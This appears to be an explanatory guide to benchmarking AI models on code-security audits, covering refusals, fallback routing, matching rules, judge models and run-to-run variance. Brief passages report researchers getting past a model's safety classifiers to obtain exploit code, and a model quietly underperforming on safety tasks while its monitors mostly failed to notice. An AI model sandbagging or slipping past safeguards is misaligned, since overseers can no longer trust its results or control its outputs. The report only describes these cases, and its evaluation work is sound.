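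A model that refuses only some cases is harder to score. Suppose a benchmark has 20 cases with one flaw each. Model A refuses 8 cases and finds the flaw in 6 of the other 12. Model B attempts all 20 and finds 8. Model A scores higher if refusals are excluded (50% against 40%) but lower if they count as misses (30% against 40%).

| Treatment of refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as misses | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
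| Excluded | 6 of 12 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Reported separately | 6 found, 6 missed, 8 refused | 8 found, 12 missed |

Counting refusals as misses makes sense for a developer who will use the model under the same restrictions, because a refused audit finds nothing. Excluding refusals measures ability more closely, but the two models are then scored on different sets of cases. Safety filters are more likely to stop requests that look dangerous, so the 12 cases that A attempted may not be typical. The tester should at least compare A with B on those 12.

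Reporting refusals separately is the best choice for a published benchmark, since readers can then calculate the percentage of flaws found with or without the refused cases. They can also see how much remains unknown. If A had attempted the 8 cases it refused, it would have found between 6 and 14 of the 20 flaws.

Refusals can also make a model look better than it is. A refusal contains no false alarms, so a model can refuse most of a test and still have high precision. Some benchmarks include repaired code to test whether the model wrongly reports a flaw, and a harness that doesn't distinguish refusals from reports of no flaw will count a refusal there as a correct answer.

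### When another model answers

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stricter classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company set these classifiers to block clearly harmful security requests and also ambiguous ones, such as requests to find vulnerabilities. Fable 5 was therefore supposed to refuse security audits.

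The response to a flagged request depended on how the tester sent it. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Through the API, the interface that other programs use, the tester got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback model. Semgrep avoided this problem in its June comparison by testing Opus 4.8 directly, since Fable 5 would have switched to it anyway.

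When Claude switches models, the app displays a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. But an automated benchmark may save only the text of each report, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had written a report.

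Another safeguard, hidden from users at first, limited Fable 5's effectiveness when they asked for help with developing leading AI models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible after an outcry, which the software developer Simon Willison describes. The safeguard was not aimed at security audits and probably affected few of them, but a tester whose requests triggered it while it was hidden would have seen only a worse answer.

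The rules for security work then changed several times within six months.

| From (2026) | Version | Requests to find flaws in source code |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Blocked or passed to Opus 4.8 |
| 12 June | Fable 5 | Model unavailable |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | Blocked or passed to Opus 4.8, with a stricter classifier |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Allowed |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Allowed, with fewer security blocks overall |

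Anthropic announced in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) that Fable 5.1 would allow vulnerability discovery in source code. A day after the release, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) confirmed in *Agents on Rails*, from their own tests on web-application tasks, that the model "does security work now".

Anthropic still blocks some security requests to Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists penetration testing and writing exploits among the blocked tasks, which Opus 4.8 still answers. In Anthropic's early testing, security blocks were about 60% less common than with Fable 5.1. But Anthropic's help page for all the Fable models still tells users to expect "high fallback rates", even though the models can help with routine security tasks. A tester should therefore expect Fable 5.2 to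 accept most source code audits, but check that Fable 5.2 wrote the reports.

The classifiers check the files that the model reads as well as the prompt, and either can trigger a block. Attack code in a project's test folder could therefore trigger one during an ordinary audit. A benchmark that requires a working exploit, as XBOW's does, is more likely to trigger blocks than one that requires only a written report.

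Other Claude models have similar limits. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can scan source code, but the weaker Opus 4.8 may answer requests for exploits, penetration tests and searches for flaws in compiled programs. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes results from a test that simulated attacks on coding agents, in which Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 57% of those sent to Opus 5. Those requests were meant to look dangerous, so Opus 4.8 should answer a much smaller share in an ordinary audit.

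Classifiers can also lower scores on tests unrelated to security. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in fields such as physics simulation and computer-aided design, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise security safeguards had intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could also account for part of the gap. On two other benchmarks, Anthropic gave a score of zero to any task on which the safeguards had intervened.

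### Restricted access and interruptions

When Semgrep tested Mythos in August, it could run the model only inside Claude Security. Semgrep could not give Mythos the standard prompt that most of the other models received, or say what the scan cost. The recall of 13.9% therefore measures Claude Security running Mythos.

Access is now somewhat wider. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, and Claude Enterprise customers can use it through Claude Security without applying. Neither route is much help to a developer running a private benchmark on a personal subscription.

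Anthropic can also run comparisons that outsiders cannot. In its own test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%. Outsiders would have to leave those safeguards on, because Anthropic does not offer Opus 5.5 in the programme that gives approved security professionals fewer restrictions. If they repeated the test, the safeguards alone might lower Opus 5.5's score.

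Testers can also lose access suddenly. On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government placed export controls on both models. The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Cooper had last updated his table on 7 June, before the release, and had only three days to add Fable 5 before the suspension.

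The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, many also found those vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

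Claude Fable 5 returned under the same name but with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also that it flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The change lowered the model's score on at least one coding benchmark. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that the June version solved 65.5% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 45.3%. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported that the relaunched version solved 54.8%, and attributed the drop to the classifier passing requests to Opus 4.8.

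That explanation is plausible, but if the flagged tasks were typical of the benchmark, Opus 4.8 would have had to answer about 53% of the benchmark's tasks to lower the score that far. The June score had a margin of error of ±6.2 points, so some of the drop may be chance. Mercor also ran the June test before the public launch, and its early access may have differed from what customers received. Whatever caused the drop, anyone comparing a new model with Fable 5 needs to know whether the Fable 5 score is from June or July.

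### Hosts, version names and aliases

Several companies may offer the same open model. Semgrep ran Kimi K3 through two of them and got a recall of 24.4% with Fireworks and 21.8% with OpenRouter. The difference is about 4 of the 144 real vulnerabilities in the test, which could easily be chance.

But hosts can cause real differences. To save money, a host may compress a model to use less memory, or limit how much text it can read or write. Bugs in the software that runs the model can also garble its requests for tools, which matters a lot in an audit where the model has to open files. Cooper saw no clear loss from compressing Qwen, but tested only that model on part of a small corpus.

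Some services choose the host for each request. OpenRouter passes requests on to other companies, and Vercel sends every DeepsecBench run through its own gateway, which selects a route and switches to another if the first fails. Three runs of one model may therefore have gone to different hosts. Readers can't tell whether they did, because Vercel's results give the model and effort setting but not the host.

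Semgrep's table also has three rows for Grok 4.6. The plain version had a recall of 20.0%, the one labelled "Exacto" 23.5% and the one labelled "Nitro" 17.4%. Semgrep does not explain the labels, but they match the names of OpenRouter's options for choosing hosts by reliability with tools and by speed, respectively. The gap between the highest and lowest recall is about 9 vulnerabilities, and Semgrep's figures don't show how much of it is due to the choice of host.

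A model sold under one name can have different safeguards depending on where a customer buys access. Anthropic updated the biology classifier for its Fable models in its own apps and API on 6 August, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services were due to get the update later.

The same name may also refer to different models over time. Providers often give each version of a model a fixed name, sometimes including a date, and also offer an alias such as "latest" that they redirect when a new version comes out. Semgrep's table has a row for "Grok Latest", with a recall of 16.0% and a cost of $1.83 per run. Grok 4.6 cost $4.84 per run, so the alias may well have pointed to a different model. Someone who uses the alias today could get yet another model.

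A fixed model name is safer, but it normally identifies only the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The provider can still change the classifiers, the default settings or the software that runs the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's classifier in July.

Providers also retire old versions, after which nobody outside the company can rerun them. A developer who plans to add cases to a private benchmark therefore needs to check when the older models will be retired and run them on the new cases before then. With an open model, the developer can avoid this by keeping copies of the weights and the software that runs them, if they have a powerful enough computer.

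### Finding these cases in the logs

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request to the API produces a normal, successful response, which is empty if the block came before the model had written anything. A harness that checks only for error messages will then record the refusal as a completed audit with no findings. To detect refusals, the tester needs to check the "stop_reason" field, which reads "refusal", and the accompanying category, which is "cyber" for security requests.

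The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes free software for running AI evaluations. According to AISI's *Fallbacks*, a refusal typically scores zero, which by default looks the same as a genuine failure. Testers can change a setting so that a refusal produces an error instead, but the first refusal will then end the whole test unless they also set the software to continue after errors.

The stop reason shows only refusals by a classifier. According to Anthropic, a refusal by the model itself appears as ordinary text. Antigravity's refusals were also text and began with an apology. To find such refusals, the tester has to read the replies that contain no report or search them for typical phrases.

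The main check for substitution is the "model" field in each response, which names the model that produced the final answer. This may differ from the model the harness requested. In a streamed response, even the name given at the start can be wrong, because a classifier may stop the first model partway through. A fallback model then continues from the unfinished text, so two models can each produce part of the same report. The usage record at the end includes a list of attempts that shows every model involved.

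After a switch, Anthropic's API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These responses lack the usual marker of a switch because no model has refused the request, but the "model" field and the usage record still show the fallback model. The API recognises a conversation by its opening content, so if a tester repeats a case with an identical prompt within the hour, the repeat may also go straight to Opus 4.8. A tester who counts three attempts by Fable could then have only one.

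If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, so the same case can produce a report at one time and a refusal at another. The AISI software supports fallback only through Anthropic's API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services, it ignores the setting and issues a warning. The same test could therefore record answers from Opus 4.8 on one service and refusals on another.

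A tester who wants to measure Fable alone should leave fallback off and count refusals separately. A tester who wants to know what a customer would get can turn it on, but should then name both models and give the share of cases each one answered. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, named both models in its entry for Fable 5, which was for the model "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8".

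To track which host and model version produced each response, the tester should record the exact model name returned with it, the host if the service reveals it, and the date and time. If a gateway chooses the host, the tester can often set it to use a single host for the whole test.

Logs are less useful if a model underperforms on purpose. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on some AI safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this.

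The logs may also not show when a provider changes what it serves under a fixed model name. The tester can check for such changes by rerunning an older model on a few unchanged cases before each new comparison. If the model's score has changed by more than its usual variation, the older results may no longer describe the current service, and the tester should rerun the model on the whole corpus before comparing anything with it.

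## Deciding whether a report counts as a find

After confirming from the logs which model wrote a report, the tester has to decide whether it describes one of the flaws listed in the ground truth. Matching rules differ so much between benchmarks that the same report can count as a find in one and a false alarm in another.

### One report under four rules

Semgrep's benchmark, for example, uses a kind of flaw called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). An application has an IDOR if it lets a user read or change a record without checking that the user has a right to that record. Semgrep (2026) explains that the hardest cases often include a check, but on the wrong object.

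Suppose a website lets people attach files to projects. When a user asks to delete attachment 7 from project 3, the code checks that the user may edit project 3 and then deletes attachment 7. It never checks that attachment 7 belongs to project 3, so anyone with a project of their own can delete other people's files. The answer key lists this bug as an IDOR in attachments.py at lines 88 to 102, which handle the request.

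A model reports an IDOR at line 214 of attachments.py. That line is in a helper function that deletes attachments, and the report explains that the helper never checks which project an attachment belongs to.

If the rule requires only the same kind of flaw, the report passes. Under this rule, which Snyk used, the report would pass even if it described a missing check elsewhere on the site. In a test made up entirely of IDORs, the rule would be useless because every IDOR report would match. Testers also disagree about what counts as the same kind. Many use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of weakness, but several entries can fit one flaw. *Proof, Not Promises*, which describes the payments company Block's tool for testing code scanners, lists three acceptable entries for a single IDOR. Appen groups related entries into families, and Sinanan-Singh found that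 requiring the exact entry instead changed models' overall scores by up to 12 percentage points.

The report also passes a rule that requires the same file, but only because the developer happened to put the helper in attachments.py. Appen's stricter rule can also require the right function, so the report would fail if the key named the function that handles the request.

It fails a rule that requires the same line, since line 214 is well outside lines 88 to 102. Block had this problem with a real flaw that let an attacker run code in another user's browser. Its matching software gave three configurations of the scanner CodeQL a recall of zero. A reviewer noticed that all three had reported the flaw in a shared helper function, while the key listed only the places that called it. Block added the helper's lines to the key, and recall rose to 100% for all three.

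The report passes a rule that requires the same cause, because a developer who followed the report would add the missing check. Suppose another report points to line 90 but claims that the code never checks the user's right to edit project 3. A developer who followed that report would duplicate an existing check and leave the flaw in place.

| Rule | Right cause, line 214 | Wrong cause, line 90 |
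|---|---|---|
| Same kind of flaw | Pass | Pass |
| Same file | Pass | Pass |
| Same line | Fail | Pass |
| Same cause | Pass | Fail |

Comparing causes is the best rule for a security audit, but it takes judgement. One way to check a match is to run the model again on the repaired code, where it should no longer report the original flaw. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, did this with 50 functions, each containing a recently published flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 34 of the flaws when it reasoned before answering and 27 with a simpler method. But in 8 of the 34 cases, it also reported the flaw in the repaired function. Excluding those cases leaves 26 flaws found with reasoning, which is no better than the simpler method's 27.

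### Partial credit, duplicates and unlisted flaws

Some reports give the right location but only part of the cause. Suppose model A fully explains 6 flaws, while model B fully explains 4 and partly explains 5 more. A leads 6 to 4 if partial finds score zero, but B leads 6.5 to 6 if each scores half a point. Cooper listed partial finds in a separate column, so readers can choose their own weighting.

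How a tester counts duplicates affects precision. Suppose a model submits 10 reports, of which 3 describe the same listed flaw and 7 are wrong. Its precision is 30% if all three count as correct, 10% if the two repeats count as false alarms, and 12.5% if the tester merges all three into one report. Merging is the fairest option, because a repeated report wastes a little time but isn't wrong. Duplicates may be rare. Liu and Böhme found only 8 among 310 reports from their own tool.

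A single report can also cover several places in the code. If six parts of a website lack the same check, the key could list one flaw or six, and a model that describes the problem once would have a recall of 100% or 17% respectively. Block lists one flaw with several locations and counts a match at any of them as a complete find. That works well if one repair fixes every location. Otherwise, a developer who repairs only the reported location leaves the others open. In Snyk's largest test application, models found some instances of a repeated flaw and missed the rest.

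An unmatched report may still be right. In Snyk's test, all 25 runs with Claude models reported an unlisted SQL injection in each of two applications. In a SQL injection, an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. The flaw was probably real in one application, but in the other, the function that looked like a database query only printed its input and returned an empty list. Snyk's scoring software counted both reports as unmatched.

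Liu and Böhme show how much this can affect precision. They manually checked the first report that their tool, Creed, produced for each of the 50 functions. Of the 50 reports, 23 matched the listed flaw, 14 described other real flaws and 13 were wrong. Creed's precision was therefore 46% if only matches count and 74% if the other real flaws count too.

### Judge models

Comparing hundreds of explanations by hand is slow, so many testers use a judge model. The judge's task is easier when it can compare a report with the answer key. Liu and Böhme gave their judge the report, the CVE description, the patch and the developer's note that came with it. They chose GPT-5.4 to judge reports written with Claude, because models tend to favour output from their own family. They also checked every match the judge accepted.

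It is harder to decide whether a report of an unlisted flaw is correct, because the judge has no answer key and must audit the code itself. Vercel relies on a judge for this when it calculates precision. A judge that is too suspicious will approve false alarms. The models in Fort's test called repaired code vulnerable, so they might make this mistake as judges. AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces 14,822 code samples for testing whether models can tell real flaws from code that only looks risky. A tester could use a similar set to choose a judge.

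A tester should check a sample of the judge's rejections as well as its acceptances. For *Beyond True or False* (2026), two researchers reviewed 400 of GPT-5's verdicts and found that 1.5% of its matches and 9.0% of its mismatches were wrong. Suppose a judge with those error rates accepts 100 reports and rejects 400. One or two of the accepted reports are wrong, but about 36 of the rejected ones should have counted, and checking only the acceptances would miss them. The true number of matches is about 135.

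The errors may also affect some models more than others. Lee and colleagues used a judge to decide whether inputs submitted by AI agents triggered the intended flaws. The judge was very accurate overall, recognising 451 of 464 successes and wrongly accepting 4 failures, but all 17 errors concerned OpenAI's Codex agent on Linux flaws. The tester should therefore report the judge's errors separately for each model, and whoever checks for those errors shouldn't know which model wrote a report or what the judge decided.

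Another way to test a judge is to give it reports deliberately written to be right or wrong. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, had GPT-5 rewrite correct audit reports on smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Some versions changed only minor details, and others no longer described the right flaw. All three judges, GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, accepted all 120 reports that were still correct. Of the 120 wrong ones, GPT-5 accepted 3 and the newer models each accepted 1. When the wrong reports began with a claim that they matched the answer key, GPT-5 accepted 4 and the newer models 1. Real near misses may be harder to judge than these artificial ones.

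Even with these small differences, changing the judge can change old scores. If a configuration missed 86 of EVMBench's 120 flaws, GPT-5 would wrongly credit it with about two of them, and a newer judge probably with one or none. Peng and colleagues concluded that the choice of judge did not affect their rankings. That is convincing for first place, where Claude Opus 4.6 led by 12 finds, but seven configurations in the middle of the table had between 33 and 35 finds, so a difference of one or two could reorder them.

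A tester who changes the judge should use the new judge to rescore every saved report, including those from older models. Block's tool labels each score with the version of the matching software and a hash of the answer key, and warns anyone who compares scores with different labels. For a judge model, the label should also include the exact model name, prompt and settings.

Block refuses to use judge models because it doesn't want to add their unpredictability to the scanner's. Fixed rules make scoring repeatable, but they can make the same mistake every time. Block's rules would have given CodeQL a recall of zero indefinitely if nobody had read the reports.

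### Semgrep's August test

Semgrep's August 2026 comparison used a judge model to score Mythos and fixed rules to score the other models. It covers only insecure direct object references (IDORs). Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026) explains that results vary too much between runs when a model looks for every kind of flaw.

Reviewers had labelled 275 places in four open-source projects, 144 of which were real IDORs. The other 131 help measure precision, because a model that reports one has definitely raised a false alarm. In an example from Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?*, a function deletes a record without checking who owns it, but this is safe because only administrators can call the function.

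Mythos matched 20 of the 144, a recall of 13.9%. The judge combined a model's reasoning with conventional software. Semgrep wrote that it was rerunning the test because of how much the matching rule had changed its results. It referred readers to its July article on Kimi K3 for details of the setup, but that article describes only fixed rules that "score every model identically". Neither article reports how often the judge agrees with people, so readers can't tell whether the judge raised or lowered Mythos's recall.

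A harsh judge probably doesn't explain most of the low recall. Mythos had 20 matches at 80% precision, which implies about 25 reports. If those were all its IDOR reports, the judge wrongly rejected at most five, and recall could have been at most 17.4%. But if Semgrep's precision figure excludes reports that matched no label, the judge may have wrongly rejected more.

Several of the other models' recall figures don't correspond to a whole number of flaws out of 144, but they do correspond to a whole number out of 119.

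| Model | Published recall | Fit out of 119 | Closest out of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 8 (6.7%) | 10 (6.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.3% | 17 (14.3%) | 21 (14.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.5% | 28 (23.5%) | 34 (23.6%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.4% | 35 (29.4%) | 42 (29.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.5% | 41 (34.5%) | 50 (34.7%) |

The published precision also fits for these five models and four other rows in Semgrep's tables. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra's precision of 83.3% matches 35 correct reports out of 42. The pattern also appears earlier, in Semgrep's June results, where the two configurations that used only a prompt fit a list of 119 flaws and the two specialised harnesses fit a list of 115.

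Semgrep may therefore have scored Mythos against a longer list than most of the other models. Its August article does not mention this possibility and also uses the total of 144 for other models, estimating that Kimi K3 found roughly 35 of them. If all 20 of Mythos's finds were also on a list of 119, Mythos's recall on that list would be 16.8%.

Averaging over several runs or projects could also produce recalls that don't fit 144. Semgrep's figures show some sign of averaging. Two days later, it published a precision of 57.5%, a recall of 59.9% and a combined score of 57.1% for its own product, but that precision and recall give a combined score of 58.7%. Averaging seems less likely to make nine rows fit the same list of 119, but the arithmetic doesn't rule it out.

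Claude Opus 5's recall also fell without explanation, from 58.8% in Semgrep's article on GLM-5.3, published on 14 August, to 38.2% eleven days later. Nine of the 11 models in the earlier table kept the same recall. Semgrep may have rerun Opus 5 or changed the list or the matching rule. Labels like Block's would show whether the list or the rule had changed.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

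After matching, many testers combine precision (P) and recall (R) into an F-score:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The tester chooses β. A value of 1 gives precision and recall equal weight and produces the F1 score that Semgrep uses. Values above 1 favour recall, and values below 1 favour precision. Vercel uses a β of 2 for DeepsecBench and multiplies the result by 100. For Claude Opus 5 at medium effort, with a precision of 70.5% and a recall of 24.7%, the calculation is:

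100 × (5 × 0.705 × 0.247) / (4 × 0.705 + 0.247) ≈ 28.4

The score is a weighted harmonic mean that gives recall four times the weight of precision. Vercel describes it as weighting recall only twice as much, which is the usual way to describe a β of 2.

The choice of β determines whether Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol comes out ahead at medium effort.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5, medium | GPT-5.6 Sol, medium |
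|---|---|---|
| Precision | 70.5% | 94.3% |
| Recall | 24.7% | 21.2% |
| F2, favours recall | 28.4 | 25.1 |
| F1, equal weight | 36.6 | 34.6 |
| F0.5, favours precision | 51.4 | 55.8 |

The two models tie at a β of about 0.73. A tester should therefore choose β before seeing the results and publish precision and recall separately, so that readers can calculate the score they need.

If neither model reported any real flaws outside the list, Opus 5 raised about 24 false alarms along with its 57 finds, and Sol raised about 3 along with its 49. Opus 5's 8 extra finds therefore came with about 21 extra false alarms. If each false alarm takes an hour, as Sinanan-Singh suggests, the extra ones add about half a week of work.

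A company checking a payment system before launch should be willing to spend that time to find eight more flaws. A volunteer who maintains a project in the evenings may not have the time and would do better with Sol. False alarms also do more harm when a team scans every code change because, as AWS points out, people who keep seeing them may stop trusting the real warnings. But a tester who can automatically check whether each reported attack works can tolerate many false alarms and should favour recall.

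F-scores also treat every flaw as equally important. Block compared three prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 on a small application and marked the flaws that any competent scanner must find. A developer choosing by F1 score would have picked the prompt that found 92% of those flaws over two that found all of them.

The best method can also depend on how many reports someone will read. In Liu and Böhme's test, a person who read only the first report on each function would have found 54% of the listed flaws when Claude reasoned before answering and 46% with Creed. With two reports per function, Creed would have led by 68% to 58%. A developer who knows how many reports they have time to read can compare models at that number, which is more useful than a score that assumes they will read every report.

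## How much results vary from run to run

Scores can differ from one run to the next even when the model, code, harness and matching rule stay the same. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, a guide to its open-source auditing tool, recommends auditing the same code more than once because a second run sometimes gives entirely different results.

### Why two runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In an audit, some of these picks determine which file the model opens or whether it calls a piece of code safe.

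*Agentic Security* (2026) reports that two customers got different numbers of findings when they rescanned unchanged code with the same model version, and explains why exact repetition is unlikely. If a run contains L random decisions, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way, the probability that two runs agree throughout is at most κ^L. For 200 decisions that each repeat 99% of the time, this limit is about 13%.

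A small early difference can change whether a run succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. On one task, two runs of the same model were identical for 93 tokens, until the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and succeeded. A model auditing code could miss a flaw in the same way, by never opening the right file.

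Both of those runs used a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one, so in theory every run should be identical. In practice, computers round the numbers in these calculations, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server is processing together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at the usual settings.

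Lowering the temperature can also change how well a model performs, and one agent's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because testers would then be measuring different behaviour from what they wanted to measure.

### The same scan five times

In June 2026, Snyk measured repeatability by having five Claude configurations audit each of ten small JavaScript projects five times, with the same prompt and harness, for 250 runs in total. The reference list was the 44 findings from Snyk's own scanner, which produced the same list every time.

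The models matched 158 findings on the list, counting each finding once for every configuration that reported it. Of these, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. The models also made 161 distinct reports that matched nothing on the list. Only 22 of those appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared in only one.

| Claude configuration | Matched findings seen in all five runs | Unmatched reports seen in all five runs | Unmatched reports seen only once |
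|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium | 25 of 25 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 25 of 26 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 26 of 35 | 6 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium | 29 of 36 | 5 of 60 | 37 of 60 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high | 29 of 36 | 5 of 54 | 25 of 54 |

Snyk concludes that correct finds are usually stable and extra reports are much noisier, but its two counting rules exaggerate the difference. A match required only the right type of flaw, so two different reports could count as the same find in two runs. An unmatched report counted as a repeat only if it gave the same type, file and line, so a model that pointed to line 40 in one run and line 42 in the next was counted as making two reports that each appeared once. The difference is large enough that some of it would probably remain under a fairer count. Snyk also benefits from the result, since it recommends combining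 models with a scanner like the one it sells.

Rerunning the models mostly added unmatched reports, which need checking. Together, the five configurations made an average of 71 unmatched reports per round and 161 distinct ones over five rounds. Matched findings rose from somewhere between 139 and 153 per round to 158 over all five, an increase of at most 14%.

A result can also be repeatable and wrong. On one project, the models reported the same false SQL injection in every run. On the largest project, Snyk found that Opus 4.6 at high effort was perfectly consistent but missed every path traversal (a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder) in all five runs.

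### Steady scores, different bugs

ZeroPath's test of Opus 4.6 on 435 vulnerable functions shows that a score can stay almost the same while the bugs the model finds change. Walker ran each of four prompts three times on every function. The prompts required different amounts of evidence for each reported flaw, and the fourth also told the model to have a second AI agent check its answer.

| Evidence required | Recall in each run | Found in at least one run | Found in all three runs |
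|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% to 28.0% | 141 | 93 |
| Limited | 24.1% to 25.5% | 127 | 92 |
| Extensive | 27.1% to 29.7% | 142 | 99 |
| Extensive, with a checker | 27.6% to 28.7% | 160 | 83 |

With the checker, recall varied by only 1.1 percentage points from run to run. But Opus found the published flaw at least once in 160 functions, and in 77 of those it also missed the flaw at least once. These differences between runs largely cancelled out over the 435 functions.

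Chance differences on individual bugs cancel out much less in a small corpus. Suppose a model always gets the same result on six of nine bugs and has an even chance of finding each of the other three. The standard deviation of its score, a measure of how far a typical run falls from the average, is almost 10 percentage points.

A model can get the same score in every run while finding different bugs. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel et al., 2026) tested six models three times on four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw, using five prompts. Qwen 3.5 scored 35% in all three runs, but for about half the combinations of plugin and prompt, it found the flaw in some runs and missed it in others.

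In their results, some models' rankings also changed from run to run. MiniMax M2.5 scored 50%, 35% and 60%, while Gemini 3.1 scored 50%, 50% and 45%. A tester who ran each model only once could have found MiniMax level with Gemini, 15 points behind or 15 points ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in all three runs, with scores from 55% to 70%.

Larger tests can have the same problem. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) ran 24 configurations twice on a real codebase whose flaws were not public. GPT-5.5 found 91 confirmed flaws in the first run and 82 in the second. Claude Opus 5 found 67 and then 86, going from 24 behind GPT-5.5 to 4 ahead. Opus found 105 different flaws across the two runs, but only 48 of them in both. Across the 24 configurations, the share of flaws found in both runs ranged from 35% to 83%. The most consistent model, Gemma 4 31B,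 found only 23 flaws in total, which is further evidence that consistency does not imply ability.

The most detailed test of repeatability comes from IBM's *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026), which scanned the Python image library Pillow ten times with GPT-5 mini. Each scan produced between 125 and 147 findings. Together they produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. The harness gave the model the same 8,115 places in the code to check each time, so nearly all the variation came from the model giving different verdicts on the same code.

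Wu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 once on the same places. One GPT-5 mini scan covered 78% of GPT-5.5's findings and 79% of the findings from another GPT-5 mini scan, so the two models' lists differed about as much as two GPT-5 mini lists did. Nobody had confirmed these findings, but the comparison shows why a test of overlap between models should also measure overlap between repeated runs of each model. Echo's comparison of three models doesn't include that measurement.

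### How precise a score is

A tester can express the uncertainty in a score as a 95% confidence interval. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times with new samples of similar bugs, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true detection rate. For small tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend either Bayesian intervals or Wilson's formula:

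(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of bugs found, n is the number of bugs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Five models in Cooper's test each found 4 of 9 bugs in one run, which gives each an interval from 19% to 73%. GPT-5.5 Pro, which ranked above them with 2 of 4, has an interval from 15% to 85%. Based on these results, GPT-5.5 Pro could be much better than those five, much worse or about the same.

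The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for tests this small. If a model finds none of nine bugs, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model would never find one. Wilson's formula gives 0% to 30%.

Heelan's test had many more runs but only one bug, which o3 found 8 times in 100 and Sonnet 3.7 found 3 times. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.2, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the models were equally good at finding this bug, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about one test in five. The gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.5, which never found the bug, has a p-value of about 0.007, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

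Suppose the true rates really were 8% and 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, Heelan would have needed about this many runs of each model:

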